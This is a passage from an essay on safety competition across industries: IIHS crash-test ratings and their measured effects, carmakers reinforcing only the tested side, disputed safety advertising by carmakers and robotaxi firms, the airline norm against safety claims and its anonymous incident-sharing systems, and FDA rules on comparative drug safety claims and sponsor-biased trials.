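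Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, included only vehicles with standard side airbags, so that having airbags could not explain differences in death rates. Among drivers hit on their own side, 347 per 100,000 died in poor-rated vehicles and 92 in good-rated ones. After adjustment for driver and vehicle, the risk was 70% lower in good-rated vehicles. Good-rated vehicles also had lower death rates in other kinds of crash, which Teoh and Lund take as a sign that stronger structures help generally. But those rates were not adjusted for who was driving, so more careful drivers may explain part of the difference.

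The small-overlap test, which IIHS added in 2012 and in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, seems to have had a weaker effect. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of vehicles rated good had a 12% lower risk of dying in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The risk was 11% lower for vehicles rated acceptable, so a good rating added almost no further benefit. The study counted all frontal crashes because federal records don't identify small-overlap ones, and the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger.

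Mueller, an IIHS engineer, describes a later analysis of side crashes in which the risk of death was lower in cars with better test measurements, not just in cars that had crossed a grade threshold. This is consistent with the test measuring something real, and may ease the suspicion that carmakers do just enough to reach each grade.

All these studies compare one car with another. None of them shows how much better the ratings made cars. Kahane explicitly declined to say how much of the fall in deaths NCAP had caused. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, do attempt an answer. They ask how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars on the road had stayed where it was when each test began:

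lives saved = F × E × (G₁ − G₀) / (1 − E × G₁).

F is the year's deaths in the relevant type of crash, E is the proportion by which a good rating lowers the death rate, and G₀ and G₁ are the shares of good-rated cars at the start and in that year. If 1,000 people die in a year, a good rating lowers the death rate by 40%, and the share of good-rated cars has risen from 10% to 60%, the rise saved about 263 lives that year. Across five tests, the total from 1999 to 2024 is 48,352 lives saved.

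That number depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that, once belted and unbelted occupants are separated, car design explains the whole difference in death rates between good-rated and other cars. But people in worse-rated cars wore belts less often, which suggests that they differed in other ways too, and the study did not adjust for age, sex or vehicle weight. The second is that IIHS caused the entire rise in good ratings. The study tried to exclude the effect of federal rules by considering only cars that already had certain airbags and stability control, but this barely changed the total. IIHS was also evaluating its own programme. The ratings very probably saved many lives, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 48,352.

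### Do ratings sell cars?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has long said that safety ratings affect car sales. Its *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) reported that sales of the Volvo S60 rose 41% in the week after the car did well in the first small-overlap crash tests. Sales of the Subaru Forester rose 14% after a good rating, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which was rated poor, fell only 2%. These are one-week changes, and *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on business* shows that the Volvo figures come only from dealers who chose to report their sales.

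Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, have much better evidence. IIHS gives its best performers a Top Safety Pick award and changes the criteria almost every year, so a car can gain or lose the award without any change in its crash results. Using these changes and Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019, they found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model's market share from 0.6% to 0.66%. Part of this may come from dealers and manufacturers advertising the award, but the cause of the extra sales makes little difference to a carmaker deciding whether to strengthen a body shell.

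Duong and Scott also describe a harm that the ratings leave out. A heavier car protects its own occupants but endangers the people it hits. In their data, an extra 1,000 pounds in the opposing vehicle raised the risk of a death by about 31%. Crash-test ratings exclude weight by design. Duong and Scott estimate that if ratings rewarded weight, buyers would respond to every 100-pound increase in the average car by choosing a car 7 pounds heavier, which would put everyone else on the road in more danger. Competition on occupant safety can therefore make people outside the car less safe, and giving buyers more information about the safety benefits of weight would make this worse.

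### The side nobody tested

When the small-overlap test began, only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had altered the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating. But the test struck only the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on that side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's passenger side caved in 13 inches further than its driver's side had, and the Nissan Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off.

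Both of those cars had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also gave way much more on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material only where the test would hit, which a buyer could have missed even after taking the car apart.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger, and IIHS itself had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. Steering columns and pedals also brace the driver's side a little. But when IIHS put the RAV4 through the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side, the car performed well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the side where American passengers sit, so Toyota had a reason to protect it. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it tested only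 the American driver's side.

IIHS began rating passenger-side crash protection in 2017 and made the result a condition of its top award for 2018. Automotive Fleet's *10 Cars Excel in IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test* (2017) reported that ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned good ratings. The next spring, FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs did too. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), nearly every vehicle it tests now does well on both sides.

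This fits a mild form of the prediction about measured effort. Passenger protection lagged, but the 2016 tests don't show that carmakers had weakened it to improve driver-side protection. The loss of life from this lag was also modest. Schumacher and colleagues credit the passenger-side test with saving 185 lives by 2024, compared with nearly 3,600 for the driver-side test.

Back-seat protection has followed the same pattern. Carmakers had done well in the original moderate-overlap test by improving protection in the front. IIHS added a rear passenger in 2022, and by March 2025, Automotive Fleet reported, the new emphasis on back seats had reduced the number of minivans and pickups among the award winners, even though minivans are marketed to families. In January 2026, IIHS's *News releases* reported that only four of the first 18 small SUVs earned a good rating in a new test for neck injuries.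 Carmakers seem able to fix almost any weakness within a few years once a test exposes it, so the choice of the next test is very important.

Any competitor could have bought a RAV4 and crash-tested it on the right side, but it was IIHS that made the result public. Most of the other models tested shared the weakness to some degree, so their makers would have had little to gain from publicizing it.

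### Regulators, insurers and liability

Cars already had to meet legal minimum safety standards when ratings began. The first federal standards took effect in 1968, and a 2024 NHTSA report that Schumacher and colleagues discuss credits most of the lives saved since then to such standards. It estimates that safety technology saved 40,348 people in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. Except for NCAP's first few years, the report doesn't estimate the effect of rating programmes separately, because it had already counted the improvements that cars were making at the same time. Adding an estimate for ratings to the estimate for safety technology would therefore count some lives twice.

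The effect of ratings on the spread of side airbags is hard to separate from other causes. No car earned a good side rating without airbags that protect the head, but Teoh and Lund point out that carmakers had also jointly committed to install them and that federal rules were coming. The government raised its standard for roofs in the same year that IIHS began testing them. The new legal minimum was only about enough for a marginal rating, so ratings probably account for much of the improvement beyond it.

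The clearest evidence that ratings made cars safer comes from passenger-side protection in the small-overlap crash test. No other organisation ran this test, and no federal standard required cars to pass it. Carmakers already faced liability for injured passengers before 2017. Then IIHS published a grade and tied an award to it, and carmakers fixed a problem that several of them had left alone for years. The grade mattered because carmakers compete for sales, but competition alone had not produced the fix.

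Insurers pay for injuries whichever brand sells best, so they gain when any company's cars become safer. They have contributed a total of about $600 million to IIHS and its sister institute. In the 1950s, Liberty Mutual commissioned crash research from Cornell, and at least one insurer cut premiums by 10% for drivers who installed seat belts.

Fear of liability may also lead a company to leave out a new precaution. The 1955 industry committee argued that it would not be "legally justifiable" for carmakers even to offer seat belts until someone had proved that they did no harm.

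### Claims without a shared test

Carmakers have kept making their own safety claims despite independent ratings. Even Volvo, which already had a strong reputation for safety, staged the evidence in American advertisements it ran in 1990. The advertisements showed a monster truck driving over a row of cars and crushing all of them except a Volvo estate. The attorney general of Texas found that the production crew had reinforced the Volvo's roof and cut through roof supports on other cars. Volvo withdrew the advertisements, published corrections and paid the state's costs. In 1991 Volvo and its advertising agency each paid $150,000 to settle a federal case.

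In October 2018, Tesla announced that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had ever tested, based on its own calculation from the agency's data. NHTSA replied that five stars was its highest rating and that it did not rank the cars that earned it. Its chief counsel then wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to demand that the company stop making the claim, and referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission. Tesla maintained that the statement was accurate. The calculation may well have been correct, but the comparison was unsound. Duong and Scott quote NHTSA's standing warning that overall scores are comparable only between cars of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other.

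The safety of driverless taxis is harder to compare, because a crash test doesn't measure how a computer drives. In July 2023 Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, ran full-page newspaper ads headlined "Humans are terrible drivers". On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits that month and said the company had not told it about the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection and had not described the dragging aloud.

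Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The original crash was largely another driver's fault, and the company might have survived it. But because Cruise had advertised its cars as safer than human drivers, it had more to lose from disclosing the details it left out.

Its main rival, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes crash counts and mileage that outsiders can download. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These results depend heavily on the choice of human benchmark, but other researchers can redo the analysis with a different one. This is still too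 few miles to learn much about deaths, because the rate for American drivers is roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over that distance.

An overall rate can also hide a specific fault. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. This problem did not show up in the injury statistics. Complaints and a federal investigation revealed it, and Waymo recalled the software in December.

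Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. It advertised large safety advantages for its driver-assistance software, based on human-supervised driving, while asking NHTSA to keep descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential. That October, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that companies that hide their fleets' data are not doing what it takes to earn the right to make roads safer. The criticism of rivals suited Waymo, but Waymo had already exposed itself to the same scrutiny.

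Waymo's openness has limits as well. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica at under 6 mph, after braking from about 17 mph. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA and announced that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The estimate may be right, but outsiders can't check it against police and regulators' records as they can a crash count.

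## Why do airlines avoid competing on safety?

Airlines almost never claim to be safer than a competitor. *Gentlemen's Agreement* (Voss, 2010), a column by the then head of the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, is named after the industry's unwritten rule that no airline speaks ill of another's safety efforts. Aircraft makers follow the rule too. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia wrote in Slate that neither Airbus nor the airlines that had chosen other planes alluded to Boeing's problems in a sales pitch (*The Aviation Industry Can't Give In to the Temptation to Compete*, 2020).

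OpenAI and Anthropic behaved very differently from airlines in 2026. Flying is extremely safe, but that is a reason for AI developers to adopt the airlines' restraint only if the restraint helped make flying safe.

### Airlines that broke the rule

Airlines used to advertise their safety records freely because they had to reassure people who were afraid to fly. Crashes killed 61 people in the United States in 1929, equivalent to about 7,000 deaths a year at today's passenger numbers. Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn't safe*, a blog post that collects safety advertisements, cites surveys from the early 1940s in which fear kept more people from flying than cost did.

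*Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015) quotes a security expert who dates the taboo on advertising safety to December 1988. Pan Am had been advertising itself as the safest and most secure airline when a bomb destroyed one of its jets over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. A federal jury later found the airline liable for wilful misconduct over its security. Lockerbie may have strengthened the taboo, but an airline had already got into trouble for talking about danger two decades earlier.

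In April 1967 Pacific Air Lines, a small Californian carrier, ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times addressed to readers with sweaty palms. It said that most people are "scared witless of flying" and that Pacific's pilots were nervous at take-off too. The airline's chief executive told Time that the campaign was "basically honest", but shareholders objected, and the two executives in charge of marketing and advertising soon left. Pacific merged with two other carriers in 1968. Its profits had collapsed before the campaign because its new jets were uneconomical on its routes, and the common claim that the advertisement bankrupted it is wrong. Pacific had also never claimed to be safer than other airlines, so the episode is better evidence about joking about crashes than about competing on safety.

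American Airlines came closer to competing on safety. In 1989 its spokesman told The Holmes Report, a public relations trade publication, that American did not build advertising around safety but did stress the skill of its pilots and mechanics. A competitor objected even to this, calling American "a company that's riding for a fall". Two years later American's chief executive, Robert Crandall, went further, telling a meeting of advertisers that airlines should stop thinking it was "not nice to talk about the quality of airline maintenance", according to an Advertising Age report quoted in Fly the Branded Skies. American had sketched a commercial to run if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, published safety statistics for each airline. The FAA never did, and the commercial did not run. In December 1995 an American jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its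 crew made navigation errors, and 159 people died. Maintenance was not to blame, but the crash would still have made a campaign about maintenance look terrible.

Kiwi International, a discount airline, did advertise its safety record. In May 1996 a jet from ValuJet, another discount airline, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Kiwi worried that passengers would associate it with ValuJet, so it ran advertisements about its "perfect safety record". That June it had to ground some of its own jets over problems with pilot training, and in September it filed for bankruptcy protection. The FAA shut it down for safety violations a few years later. Kiwi's claim was apparently true, since it had never had a fatal crash, but that was very weak evidence of safety for such a small airline.

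The most famous breach came from a manufacturer. In 1999, when its four-engine A340 was losing sales to Boeing's twin-engine 777, Airbus ran an advertisement with a picture of a jet over a stormy sea. Airbus told readers that over the middle of the Pacific they would want to be "in the middle of four engines". Boeing complained that Airbus had broken an unwritten understanding, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2012), but the reaction from Airbus's customers was more damaging. FlightGlobal's *Continental boss hits out at Airbus A340/ETOPS campaign* reported that Gordon Bethune, Continental Airlines' chief executive, had told Airbus that the advertisement made his company less likely to trust its products. Continental flew 777s, so Airbus had in effect told Continental's passengers to be afraid of flying with the airline. Airbus withdrew the advertisement, tried a milder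 version three years later, and got the same response.

Airbus also had no support from the accident record, since no passenger had yet died in a crash of either plane. It was inviting readers to infer the risk of death from the number of engines, but that risk also depends on how reliable each engine is and on everything else that causes crashes.

The rule against competing on safety became less clear during the pandemic. Most airlines advertised cleaning programmes in a way that made flying in general seem safe, without comparing themselves to other airlines. Cranky Flier's *Delta Tempts Fate as It Triples Down on Health and Safety* (2021) argued that Delta took a different approach, and that some of its later health claims broke the rule, although blocking middle seats had not.

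### Reasons for the silence

Crashes are too rare for an honest comparison between airlines, and an airline that advertised a better record would often just have been lucky. Suppose one large airline has a fatal crash every 10 million flights on average and another has one every 5 million, and each makes a million flights a year. After ten years we would expect one crash at the first airline and two at the second, but there is a 39% chance that the more dangerous airline will have an equal or better record.

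Airlines also believe that any talk of safety frightens passengers away from flying altogether. A spokesman for the airlines' trade association told The Holmes Report in 1989 that an airline that talks about safety and then has an accident looks worse than if it had kept quiet. In a poll that year, 64% of Americans said that flying had become less safe over the previous five years, although the long-term accident rate was falling. But the evidence that safety advertising adds to such fears consists of anecdotes and the opinions of people who sell airline tickets, and nobody seems to have tested the effect on passengers.

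Airlines have got around this problem by advertising safety indirectly. Their advertisements show experienced pilots and careful ground crews without mentioning safety. The Israeli airline El Al, which had a very strong reputation for security, relied on passengers seeing its guards, its non-stop flights, and its request to arrive two hours early. Its American publicist said that boasting would be "like issuing a challenge". These are still safety claims, but they are too vague for anyone to check.

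The argument that matters most for AI developers is that airlines learn from each other's mistakes, and might stop reporting them if competitors used the reports in advertisements. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly escaped hitting a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no established way to warn TWA's. About six weeks later, on December 1, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

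The two airlines already followed the norm against advertising on safety, but the warning still didn't reach the people who needed it. Similarly, if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped criticising each other, neither would learn about the other's near misses unless someone built a channel for sharing them.

### Are some airlines actually safer?

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent decades trying to answer this. He measures the death risk per flight, which is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will not survive it. Savage quotes the results of Barnett's 2010 study, which covered the years 2000 to 2007:

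| Airlines from | Death risk per flight |
|---|---|
| Traditional rich countries, such as Canada and Japan | 1 in 14 million |
| Newly rich or newly industrialised countries, such as Singapore and Brazil | 1 in 2 million |
| Other developing countries | 1 in 800,000 |

At the lowest of these risks, someone who took one flight a day would go about 38,000 years on average before dying in a crash, compared with about 2,200 years at the highest. Differences between the groups were highly significant, but differences within each group were not. Mainstream airlines that compete for the same passengers therefore have little safety advantage to advertise, as theory predicts when buyers can't compare safety.

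Savage thinks that routes between rich and poor countries are an exception, because airlines from both compete on them. But in an earlier study covering 1987 to 1996, Barnett and Alexander Wang found no evidence that rich countries' airlines were safer than developing countries' airlines on the routes that both flew. Much of the gap in the national averages may come from conditions where the planes fly, such as airports, weather and air traffic control. The averages could therefore easily mislead a passenger choosing between two airlines on the same route.

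New airlines are harder to judge. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a survey of the economics of airline safety, describes a study by Barnett and Mary Higgins that compared established US airlines with 19 that had started flying jets after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. From 1979 to 1986, the death risk per flight was 1 in 11.8 million on the established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on the new ones, more than 13 times as high. But only three of the new airlines had any passenger deaths in domestic service, in one crash each, so the other 16 could all have advertised that no passenger had died on their domestic flights.

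Other studies that Rose reviews count all accidents instead of deaths, and most of them find new airlines no worse than old ones. One found that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents. So how safe new airlines look depends on the measure, and any airline that advertised its safety could choose the measure that favored it.

### Sharing without names

The TWA crash led to the first of three systems that American aviation now uses to share reports of what goes wrong. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports, and the scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

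A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant who sees or makes a mistake can send NASA a report. Analysts read it, may phone the sender for details, and then remove the names of people and airlines. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. In return, the FAA cannot use the report as evidence against the sender, and if it learns of the violation in some other way, it waives the penalty as long as the sender reported within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

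Flight recorder data can show how often events happen, which ASRS can't because it depends on what people notice and choose to report. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which began in 2007, pools recorder data and staff reports from airlines that do nearly all US commercial flying. MITRE, a nonprofit government contractor, holds the data. An airline can compare how often its own planes approach a runway too fast, for example, with the industry average, but it can't look up a competitor's figure. The FAA sees the pooled results and has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. Members may use the data only to improve safety, so they can't use it in marketing.

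The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides what to do about the problems. It was formed in 1997, after the ValuJet crash and the loss of a TWA jet off Long Island had killed 340 people in a single summer. Its members are airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. Its analysts estimate how many past accidents each proposed precaution would have prevented and weigh that against the cost. The members then agree to adopt the best precautions, usually without waiting for a regulation.

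| | What goes in | Who can identify the airline | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Reports from individuals | NASA staff, until they remove the names | A public database without names |
| ASIAS | Flight data and staff reports from airlines | MITRE; each airline can identify only itself | Industry averages and trends, for members and the FAA |
| CAST | Accident investigations and ASIAS findings | Anyone, for accidents; no other member, for pooled data | A list of agreed precautions |

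After a serious accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, publishes a detailed report naming the airline. Names stay out of the system when nobody has been hurt, because outsiders would never hear about those cases if the people involved kept quiet.

### How much safer did this make flying?

CAST's original goal was to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80% in ten years. The FAA reports a fall of 83% between 1998 and 2008 and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". One of the biggest gains came from cockpit equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. CAST promoted this equipment, but the FAA also required it in a rule issued in 2000. Comparing the risk before and after can't separate the effect of CAST's work from the effect of the rule.

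Flying was also getting safer long before CAST existed. Barnett and Higgins found that the death risk on US domestic jets fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. At that pace, the risk would have fallen by about 74% over CAST's decade. But progress was not steady. Rose found that accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the long-term trend, and the mid-1990s were bad years. CAST may have helped progress resume, or the 1990s may have been unlucky and the next decade would have looked better even without CAST.

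The case for ASRS and ASIAS rests more on how they work than on measured results. A warning could have saved the TWA passengers in 1974, and pooled data can reveal a hazard at an airport even if no single airline flies there often enough to notice it. The systems very probably prevent accidents, but nobody can say how many, because nearly all US airlines take part and there is no comparable group that stayed out.

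### Voss's case against silence

Voss wanted to end the gentlemen's agreement not to compete on safety. In 2010 he argued that many leading airlines do far more than the law requires, and that a competitor that does only the legal minimum can undercut them on price. He warned that if nobody may point out this difference in public, price competition will drag standards down to the legal minimum, much as good cars disappear from Akerlof's used-car market.

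Regulators can't simply raise the minimum to keep up, because US agencies have to show that a safety rule is worth its cost. *Harsh Truth* (Voss, 2012) explains that the FAA could count about $6.4 million for each life a rule would save. A rule costing $640 million would need to save 100 lives, and the FAA would have to base that estimate largely on past accidents. By then no major US airline had had an accident in over a decade, which made further safety rules harder to justify.

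The FAA got around this by making new programmes voluntary, including flight data monitoring, which many other countries required. Voss thought the voluntary approach had been extremely successful in reducing accidents. But it also widened the gap between airlines that joined and any that did not.

He wanted the industry to set standards jointly and publicly, measure airlines against them, and name those that refused, rather than have each airline boast about its own record. Aviation already had some of this. To join the International Air Transport Association, for instance, airlines have to pass its safety audit. Aboulafia, who defends the silence, also wants shared standards, but he wants airlines to exceed them quietly, without anyone naming the laggards.

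The ValuJet case supports Voss's argument. In February 1996, FAA staff suggested in an internal memo that the agency consider making the airline prove again that it was fit to fly. The FAA did not act on the memo or tell passengers, and a ValuJet plane crashed three months later. Competitors that suspected a problem had no incentive to break the taboo against competing on safety. Passengers can avoid an airline with a bad safety reputation only after someone has made its problems widely known.

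### Do airlines cut safety under pressure?

If Voss is right, airlines short of money should have more accidents. Rose tested this in a 1990 study of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 5 percentage points (from 5% to 10% of revenue, for example), its accident rate the following year was about 5% lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15% lower. A separate study of nearly 100 airlines found the same relationship for total accidents.

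The effect came from small and medium-sized airlines. For the smallest in the sample, the same rise in margin went with about 20% fewer reported incidents, but the largest airlines reported slightly more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggests this may be because the public knows more about big airlines, they can borrow more easily in bad years, and the FAA may watch them more closely. Savage describes a later study, covering 1980 to 2002, that found a similar pattern. A Canadian study, however, found that higher margins went with more accidents among smaller airlines, although higher maintenance spending went with fewer.

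Profits are only an indirect measure of corner-cutting, and accidents could be causing low profits, since they cost money. Still, the evidence suggests that financial pressure can weaken safety where outsiders aren't looking, which is the mechanism Voss described.

Flying did not become more dangerous when competition increased across the industry. After 1978, US airlines could compete on price for the first time in decades. The accident rate for established jet airlines fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and the rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. Equipment failures therefore caused a smaller share of accidents, whereas that share should have grown if airlines had saved money by neglecting maintenance. Another study that Rose reviews looked at the histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. Airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation,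 but the engines were no more likely to shut down, so some of the maintenance they cut had apparently done little good.

The decline Voss feared did not show up in deaths after 2010 either. The last major US airline crash before his column was in February 2009, when a flight operated by the regional carrier Colgan Air crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The next was in January 2025. This doesn't refute him, because the rules changed in the meantime. Weeks after his column appeared, Congress, under pressure from the Buffalo victims' families, ordered the FAA to write new rules on pilot fatigue, experience and safety management. The legal minimum therefore rose, which Voss had doubted could happen without further deaths.

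### Silence or regulation?

Comparisons between countries suggest that a norm against competing on safety isn't enough to make flying safe. Airlines around the world generally avoid attacking each other's safety, yet in Barnett's data the death risk was more than 17 times as high in the worst group of countries as in the best. The history of advertising is also weak evidence that the norm improves safety. Airlines boasted about safety when flying was dangerous and stopped as it became safer, but the improvement in safety may well have caused the change in advertising, since an airline has little to gain by mentioning safety once most passengers assume they will arrive alive.

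Strict rules and public investigations are a more likely explanation for airline safety. In *We Are at a Crossroads*, Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, argues that nearly every rule of recent decades came from the investigation of an accident. Brookings' *Airlines Are Safer Than Ever* argues instead that regulators know too little to control what firms do, and that the market, with some help from liability, gives airlines enough reason to behave well.

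In 1978 the FAA imposed much stricter requirements on small commuter airlines' pilots, maintenance and equipment. Rose reports that these airlines' passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because there were fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed. She calls the effect dramatic. But jet airlines, which the 1978 rules did not cover, cut their accident rate by 54% over the same years. Death rates and accident rates are different measures, but the comparison suggests that the rules explain less of the commuter airlines' improvement than the commuter figures alone would indicate.

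Rose also mentions that commuter airlines flying as part of the network of Allegheny, a larger carrier, were as safe as the jet airlines from 1970 to 1980, even though commuter airlines in general were much more dangerous. Their routes and planes are unlikely to explain all of this. Allegheny could inspect its partners and had its own reputation to protect, so it may have made them safer in a way passengers could not, acting more like a customer auditing a supplier than a rival making accusations.

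The best argument for the norm is therefore indirect. It may make airlines willing to share data they would otherwise guard, and the sharing probably saves lives. No major airline has stopped sharing data to compete on safety in its advertising, so nobody knows how much open rivalry would damage the sharing. Airlines might still share data candidly even if they criticised each other over publicly visible problems, because rules keep the shared data out of advertisements and enforcement cases.

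Sharing safety data also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Pilots had been reporting close calls with helicopters there for years. The NTSB reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had the data, but it closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

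## What did rival safety claims do in the market for medicines?

Drug companies in the United States are allowed to advertise that their product is safer than a competitor's, a claim airlines avoid making. The law requires drug companies to have evidence first, and a regulator can tell them to stop. Because of these rules, competing safety claims should be at least as likely to inform buyers of medicines as buyers in any other market.

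### What a company must prove

Under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees prescription drug advertising, an advertisement is misleading if it suggests that one drug is safer than another in some respect without substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. For a comparison, that normally means a head-to-head trial, which randomly assigns patients to one drug or the other. Since 2018, FDA guidance has allowed somewhat weaker evidence for claims consistent with a drug's approved label, as long as the evidence is scientifically appropriate and statistically sound. According to Pink Sheet's *Comparative Claims*, the guidance led more companies to consider making comparisons, though lawyers warned that playing down a drug's dangers could still bring enforcement.

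The FDA usually sees an advertisement only when the public does. If it objects, it sends the company an "untitled letter" or, in worse cases, a warning letter, and publishes it. In April 2025 Mayne Pharma received an untitled letter about slides promoting Nextstellis, a contraceptive pill. Fierce Pharma's *Mayne hit by 'misleading' drug safety claims from the FDA* reported that the slides suggested its form of oestrogen was safer than the usual one and had "a low impact on breast tissue". But women who have or have had breast cancer must not take Nextstellis. AGG's *OPDP Is Still Standing* explains that none of the studies Mayne cited supported its comparisons, and that one was a laboratory and animal study. The FDA later closed the case because Mayne appeared to have addressed the violations.

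The risk of getting such a letter has varied widely under the same law. The FDA's promotion office sent five in all of 2024, so a company deciding that year whether to stretch a claim had little reason to expect one. On September 9, 2025, the agency sent more than 60, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026). By late July 2026 the office had sent 21 untitled letters that year, and Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, suspected that some of them were filler to meet a quota.

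Strict enforcement can also keep useful safety information out of advertisements. In May 2026 the FDA objected to a television advertisement for Brukinsa, a leukaemia drug, that gave rates of heart problems for Brukinsa and its competitor ibrutinib. The figures came from a head-to-head trial in which about 5% of patients on Brukinsa and 13% on ibrutinib developed an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. The FDA accepted that this difference met the trial's own criteria for statistical significance. But it said that the trial was too small to demonstrate a clinically meaningful difference, and that the claim was therefore misleading. Even so, Brukinsa may well be easier on the heart than ibrutinib.

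A company can also imply that its drug is safer than a rival's by leaving out risks. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) describes a patient brochure for Alymsys, a near-copy of the cancer drug Avastin. The brochure omitted several serious risks and assured patients that most side effects would go away. The FDA objected that this made Alymsys look safer than Avastin, when the agency had approved Alymsys because the two drugs did not differ in any way that mattered to patients.

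### How to win a head-to-head trial

A company that wants to make a permitted comparison usually has to pay for the trial, and then gets to design it. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined how this affected trials of newer antipsychotics, the drugs used for schizophrenia. It found 42 reports of head-to-head trials, 33 of them with drug company funding. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, with the drug names and doses hidden, and judged which drug each abstract favoured. They judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug.

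The results contradicted each other. Five trials funded by Eli Lilly favoured its own drug, olanzapine, over risperidone, and three funded by risperidone's maker, Janssen, favoured risperidone. Nobody needed to falsify anything to get such results, because the design offered plenty of room:

- **Dose.** Above about 8 mg a day, risperidone causes more movement problems without working better. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg, but some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg works best.
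- **Patients.** Risperidone had been on sale for over five years when newer drugs were tested against it. Few reports said whether the trial had excluded patients who had already failed to improve on it. Including them would favour the newcomer.
- **Endpoint.** A company whose drug was known to cause little weight gain could run a trial about weight gain against a drug known to cause a lot. Some trials also set out to show only that a drug was "not inferior", and accepted a little over 60% of the competitor's effect as good enough.
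- **Reporting.** Some reports gave the sponsor's advantages in detail and its drug's side effects in a sentence at the end, or not at all.

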